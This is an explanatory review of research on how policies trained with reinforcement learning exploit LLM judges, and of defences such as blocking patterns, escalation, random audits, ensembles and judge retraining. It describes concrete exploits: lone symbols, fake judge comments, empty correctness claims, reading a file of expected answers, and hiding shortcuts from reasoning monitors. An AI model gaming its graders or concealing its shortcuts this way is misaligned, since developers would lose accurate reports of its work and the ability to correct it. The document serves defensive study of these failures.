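| B | 3% | 40% | 256 × 0.03 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 |

The policy will probably exploit B first, although the judge is more likely to accept A. A developer who ranked the judge's flaws by error rate alone would mistakenly fix A first.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. They used seven judges and 14 known patterns, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and bare claims that the answer was correct. The judges could see the correct answer, so they only had to compare it with the policy's. The researchers also submitted the patterns as answers to 471 problems and measured how often each judge wrongly accepted them.

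On its own, the policy produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to exploit even if a judge accepted them all. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by training the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these amounts across three versions of the policy. A pattern that was rare in one version was therefore common in another, while each judge's error rate for it stayed the same.

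A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often in 6 runs and the one the policy produced most often in 2, including one run where it was both. In the other 5 runs, it was neither.

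Six further runs were a stricter test because the researchers planted only two patterns in each and recorded their predictions before training. In one run, a claim to have solved the problem with "advanced algorithms" appeared in 2.1% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. A claim that known theorems proved the answer correct appeared in 0.6%, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The algorithms claim had an exposure of 3.3, compared with 1.35 for the theorems claim, and it took hold by step 60. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in all six runs, and in three of four runs in which the researchers blocked one flaw.

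The error rate is still useful for the rougher question of which patterns the policy will exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher error rate 94% of the time. Exposure was much better mainly at predicting which of several serious flaws would dominate.

Exposure also helped predict when a pattern would take hold. Patterns took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. In the main runs, which lasted 300 steps, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Pattern A in the example, with an exposure of 1.5, might therefore not have taken hold.

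The prediction covers only the first pattern. In three of the six stricter runs, the other pattern later replaced it, even though the other pattern's starting exposure was less than 1.5. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, they compete mainly with each other, and the pattern gains little. If the policy still occasionally produces a pattern that the judge accepts more often, that pattern can then overtake the first.

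These experiments show which planted flaw the policy ends up exploiting, but not how often it would find such flaws without help. In three comparison runs without planting, no pattern became established. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs, far more than anyone would expect in ordinary training data, but only 3% to 3.8% in the six stricter runs. The policy was small, and a larger one may find errors beyond the 14.

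### Why hard problems make it worse

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that began with planted patterns, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4.

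GRPO's comparison within each group helps to explain this. An answer becomes more likely only if it scores above the group's average. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability a and the average answer with probability q, the pattern's expected advantage is roughly:

(a − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

Early in training, the judges that were easy to exploit accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. Suppose a judge accepts a certain trick 40% of the time. On hard problems, the trick's expected advantage is about +0.47, so training promotes it. On easy problems, its expected advantage is −0.5 because an honest attempt is more likely to succeed, so training suppresses it. Even when the trick works on an easy problem, its advantage is smaller because most other answers in its group also scored 1. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted trick had about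 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones.

The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of experiment, in which a model trained on its own verdicts. When the model could not write out its reasoning, it solved only about 20% of a set of school maths problems. Training raised the share of answers it approved from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model could reason at length, it solved about 84% of a similar set, which left fewer wrong answers to approve, and approvals exceeded accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

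This is awkward for developers, because a policy has little left to learn from problems it can already solve.

### Fluent mistakes

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, without planting any errors in the judges. The judges were given each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and most were larger than the policy. The policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

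Under a judge with 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91. The policy's accuracy didn't improve, and by the end it had fallen from 0.33 to 0.25. The table compares three judges from the same family, Qwen2.5, with a control in which Wang rewarded correct answers directly:

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts, start → end | Accuracy, start → end | Wrong answers the judge accepts, start → late in training |
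|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 3-billion judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 7-billion judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Correct answers | – | 33% → 32% | – |

Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the largest accepted nearly half of them by the end of training. Size was a poor predictor of this error rate across model families. Late in training, Qwen judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, compared with 76% for Llama judges and 89% for OLMo judges in the same size range.

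Most of the mistakes were ordinary errors in confident, well-written solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. A filter for stray symbols or empty phrases would miss such errors.

Accuracy measured during training could also mislead a developer. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the smaller policy's training answers rose from 24% to a peak of 39%, but its test accuracy hardly changed. The software draws each training answer partly at random, whereas Wang's main test used the policy's most likely words. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent at giving the answers it was already most likely to give.

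The control matters because a policy may fail to improve for reasons unrelated to the judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on a bigger test, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.096. No judge produced a clear gain for that policy, so it failed to improve because of the judges' rewards. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 from correct-answer rewards, too little to distinguish from zero, so the short training may explain why it didn't improve under the 3-billion-parameter judge. Short training can't explain why its accuracy fell to 9% under the smallest Qwen judge, since accuracy stayed at about a third when Wang rewarded correct answers.

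Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem with larger models and harder questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions, and a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they reviewed the criteria the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it. In medicine, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A typical error was to give credit when an answer met only one of two requirements.

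### Does the judge matter more, or the gap?

Researchers disagree about why some judges fail sooner than others. Some think the judge's own quality matters most. Others emphasise the gap in ability between judge and policy, which would mean that a judge that works well today could fail against a more capable policy. This matters to companies that hope to use an older or cheaper model to train a better one.

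Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The policy began to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its answers contained them. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, the policy exploited it sooner.

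That result fits either view, because weakening a judge lowers its quality and changes the gap. A better test keeps the judge the same and varies the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In all three cases, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Like Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes, this suggests that the judge matters more than the policy's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites mixed evidence. In some research, more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, but in one case a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

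Wang chose combinations of judge and policy to separate the two explanations. The 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of its 0.5-billion policy, while the 7-billion judge was about five times the size of its 1.5-billion policy. If a larger lead over the policy protected a judge, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge. Instead, after about 26 steps it accepted half of the wrong answers it had originally rejected, while the 7-billion judge took 90 steps to reach that point. A second pair of combinations gave a result in the same direction.

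Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start wrongly accepted fewer answers at the end. The rank correlation was −0.69, compared with −0.30 for the gap. With so few combinations, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge that is clearly less capable than the policy, the case that Kenton and colleagues worry about.

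*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that larger judges produced better creative writing even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. But the results also show that a good judge is hard to define. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once, yet in seven of eight comparisons the policies they trained reached a lower peak. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The results also depend on a larger model's decisions about which stories were better, and that model agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of pairs.

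*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies easily exploited judges that didn't reason. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well when a stronger model graded them, partly because they had learned to write answers that deceived other judges too. A high score from a stronger judge may therefore reflect errors that the two judges share.

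A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it in training. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, one judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's normal answers, yet policies exploited it in all three of its main runs on hard problems. Another was 98.5% accurate, and no policy exploited it. A judge can be right about almost everything a policy usually writes and still accept a "{". Exposure also suggests that neither the judge's quality nor the gap in ability is enough to predict whether a policy will exploit the judge. A more capable policy gets more answers right, which leaves fewer errors to reward, but its wrong answers may also be more convincing. Nor can we tell from a policy's size how often it will produce the particular wrong answers that a judge accepts.

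## What patching and escalation can do for a training judge

Platforms usually respond to a new disguise by blocking it, and they send posts that their software can't classify confidently to a person. A developer can try both methods with a judge that a policy has learned to fool. In experiments, blocking single flaws has helped only briefly, and the doubtful cases have been the wrong ones to escalate. It is probably better for experts to review a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted.

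### Blocking one flaw at a time

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their training runs on hard problems. The only change was a rule that rejected a particular pattern regardless of the judge's verdict. Before training, they predicted which pattern the policy would exploit using exposure, which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't help, because the policy had originally exploited a different pattern, which it produced more often, and it exploited that one again. In the other two runs, each 300 steps long, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. The policy then exploited another one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

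Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the judge's error rates alone would have predicted none. In the fourth run, exposure pointed to a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the formula for hard and easy problems gives the message an expected advantage of only about 0.09. The policy instead exploited a claim to have used "advanced algorithms", which the judge accepted 61% of the time, for an expected advantage of about 0.8.

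Across all the runs, there were six in which a second pattern took over later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Between the two takeovers, the judge accepted 68% to 100% of answers with the second pattern, compared with 39% to 93% for the first. In the ones with two planted patterns, the second takeover came 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first. In another run with two planted patterns, the policy had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, so that pattern never took over. A developer who blocks a flaw partway through training therefore needs to measure again what the policy produces, because a ranking from before training may be out of date.

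These blocks also worked unusually well because software can recognise a lone "{" almost perfectly. It has no comparable rule for the confident arithmetic mistakes that policies learned in Wang's experiments.

Replacing the judge can fix many known flaws at once. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026, giving both the same instructions. The 35-billion-parameter model accepted "{" as the answer to 84.7% of problems, while the 27-billion-parameter model accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. They didn't train a policy against the 27-billion-parameter model, so it may have flaws that the 14 patterns don't cover.

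### Rewriting the judge's instructions

A developer can also tell the judge what to watch for. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of trying this in systems that review contracts and code, where one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Like reinforcement learning, this process searches for whatever the judge rewards, though it changes only the instructions and not the models themselves.

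One judge checked whether an agent's explanations matched those of human contract reviewers, and it gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimising model detected this and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding faulty clauses.

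Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 54 collections of code:

| Version of the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 46.3% |
| Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% |
| Maximum scores for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 46.3% |
| Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% |
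| Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 | 42.6% |
| Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 | 51.9% |

Rewriting the criteria four times didn't help, but changing the order of the output did, and Wahi concludes that constraints work better than advice. That may be right, but the gain was only five matches over the previous version, and Wahi ran each version once. The creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues suggested that better agreement on a fixed set doesn't guarantee a better judge for training.

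The final version of the judge matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 collections Wahi used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set. If the full set included those 15, the judge matched only about 41% of the ratings on the other 39. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because engineers rated only the 15 and a model tuned to agree with the engineers rated the rest. Still, a developer who tested the judge only on the tuning examples would have greatly overestimated how often it matched the ratings.

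### Why doubtful cases are the wrong ones to escalate

Moderation systems can send uncertain posts to a person for review. The equivalent in training would be to send an answer to an expert, or to a more expensive model, whenever the cheap judge has low confidence. This helps with genuinely borderline answers. But training makes answers more common when the judge scores them highly, so the judge is usually confident about the answers that exploit it. If experts see only answers that the judge gives a 30% to 70% chance of being right, they will never see an exploit that it rates at 95%.

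Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a judge's confidence as the reward. They asked the judge whether each answer to a school maths problem was correct, and rewarded the policy with the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained on the true answers. When they trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer or add empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A rule that escalated only low-confidence answers would have missed these answers, because the judge was confident in them.

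Another option is to use several judges and escalate the answers they disagree about. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what this would miss. Suppose each judge's error consists of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own, and that these parts are independent. With J judges:

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

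expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. If four judges make only separate errors with a variance of 1, their expected disagreement is 0.75, and averaging reduces the error variance to 0.25. If they make only shared errors with a variance of 1, they never disagree, and the average is as wrong as any single judge. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone without further assumptions. Detecting one takes some outside measure of quality.

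*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks. Two language models judged whether the agents had cheated, and people checked some of the verdicts. The two models agreed in 23 of the checked cases, and both were wrong in 5 of those. The researchers had picked difficult cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower.

TikTok reviews videos again once they have drawn many views. This may be a better approach to copy, because it doesn't depend on the software having low confidence in its decision. A developer could similarly review any type of answer that is quickly becoming more common, even if the judge's confidence is high. This would work best for repeated phrases and symbols, which are easy to count.

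Developers can also look for signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, but penalising those signs may only hide the problem. Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but took more of them without saying so.

### Auditing accepted answers at random

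A random audit avoids relying on the judge's confidence. The developer draws answers at random from those the judge accepted, and an expert checks each one. If a share s of accepted answers are exploits and the expert checks n of them, the chance of finding none is:

(1 − s)ⁿ

If 2% of accepted answers are exploits, an audit of 200 finds four on average, and the chance of missing them all is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Rarer exploits are easier to miss:

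| Exploits among accepted answers | Average number found in 200 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 1% | 2 | 13% |
| 2% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

To have a 95% chance of finding an exploit that makes up 0.5% of accepted answers, the expert would have to check about 600.

The planted patterns in Lyu and colleagues' main runs would have been fairly easy to find this way. On hard problems, the judges that were easy to exploit accepted about 54 answers in each early step. The lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold was 1.92 rewards per step, or about 3.6% of those accepted answers. Even at that rate, an audit of 200 accepted answers would have turned up about seven examples before the pattern took hold. Six such audits, spread over a run, would require checking 1,200 answers, or 1.6% of the 76,800 that the policy produced.

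These calculations assume that the expert recognises every exploit. A lone "{" is obvious, but a tired expert can miss one wrong sum in a fluent solution. If the expert notices only half of the exploits, a 2% problem is as hard to find as a 1% problem, and the chance of missing it rises from 1.8% to 13%. The developer also has to keep drawing new samples, because an audit at the start can't find a pattern that the policy begins to produce later.

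Wahi's systems use another check that doesn't depend on the judge. Their tests include a few cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score suggests cheating. The idea came by accident, when some agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases even though one case wrongly required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents had found a file containing the expected answers. Without access to the file, the score was 68.1%. A developer could test a judge in a similar way by mixing in answers known to be wrong, though this would reveal only the kinds of error the developer had thought of.

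Finding an exploit doesn't remove it, but developers can use the correct answers that experts supply in training. Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the true answer to a small share of the problems. With 10% of the answers, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it declined slightly but didn't collapse.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If the judge gives one answer a 99% chance of being right and another 90%, their rewards differ by only about 0.1. If the judge has the true answer and gives a wrong one a 1% chance, the wrong answer's reward is about 4.6 lower than that of an answer rated at 99%. A few such cases can therefore outweigh many small differences.

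This was one small model on school maths, where a judge with the true answer only needs to compare two numbers. Even that can fail, since some of Lyu and colleagues' judges had the correct answers and still accepted a "{".

### Several judges instead of one

Averaging several judges' scores should help if an answer that fools one doesn't fool the others. Rentschler and Roberts averaged scores from the policy itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found empty phrases that most of the four judges accepted. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that in earlier research, ensembles slowed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

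Afrin and Shihab calculated how much an additional judge adds. If the judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, then J judges are worth this many independent ones:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

In one test, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 1.8 independent ones. Adding one judge that makes different mistakes would help more than adding several similar ones.

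Such judges may be hard to find. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the same trivial strings, such as the word "Solution" alone, fooled many judges, including leading commercial models of the time.

An ensemble can still be worth having. In another test, Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each maths problem and let the judges choose the best. Panels of five chose a correct answer more often than single judges did, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and inflated the chosen answers' scores much less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average at choosing correct answers.

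But the panel of five chose a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the judges had many wrong answers to reject. The test also only had the judges choose between finished answers. Training a policy against them would probably search more thoroughly for their shared errors.

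### Retraining the judge

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found for spam filters was frequent retraining. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* applies the same idea to reward models, which are judges that produce a score. The researchers used reinforcement learning to generate answers that fooled leading reward models, then added these answers to the models' training data. The retrained models were harder to exploit, and policies trained on their scores performed better.

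*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found benefits for policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained on the hardened reward models' scores tended to stay closer to their starting point, and a language model preferred their answers. That preference is weaker evidence than a check by people, because the language model may share some of the reward models' errors. Hardening the reward models more strongly kept the policies even closer to their starting point, but made no statistically significant difference to the language model's preferences.

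Retraining can also cause problems. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that when the policy and the judge train against each other, the policy's target keeps changing and training can become unstable. A judge can also become too cautious and give low scores to good answers, so the policy never learns to produce them. Platforms face the same trade-off when they lower a classifier's threshold and remove more permitted posts.

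Retraining a judge only on the policy's latest exploits could also repeat the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues saw with spam, in which old tricks worked again after retraining. It seems wise to keep earlier exploits in the training data.

Some developers update the judge while the policy is still learning. WebRL, a system for training AI agents that use websites, trains its reward model on the policy's current behaviour, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). The judge is therefore trained on the kinds of answer it has to score. But the survey describes keeping judges reliable during prolonged training as an open problem.

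Updating a judge isn't enough without new evidence about which answers are right. In Rentschler and Roberts' main experiment, the policy was its own judge, so every improvement to the policy also changed the judge. The policy still learned to fool the judge during long training. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them. Random audits can supply some of the missing evidence because their labels come from outside the judge and the policy.

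### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

Developers can learn only so much from content moderation, because a model in training receives a score for every answer and doesn't have to stay comprehensible to a human audience. A platform can slow evaders down by telling them less, but a developer can't withhold the scores, because the model is supposed to learn from them. Users who disguise their posts heavily also risk losing readers. The model doesn't face that risk, though penalising it for moving far from its starting point provides some of the same deterrent.

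Both differences suggest that evasion can develop faster in training than on a platform. When Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploited pattern, the delay of 10 or 20 steps lasted only about 2,600 or 5,100 more answers. But a developer can pause training, repair the judge and return to an earlier version of the policy, whereas a platform has to repair its filters while people keep posting.
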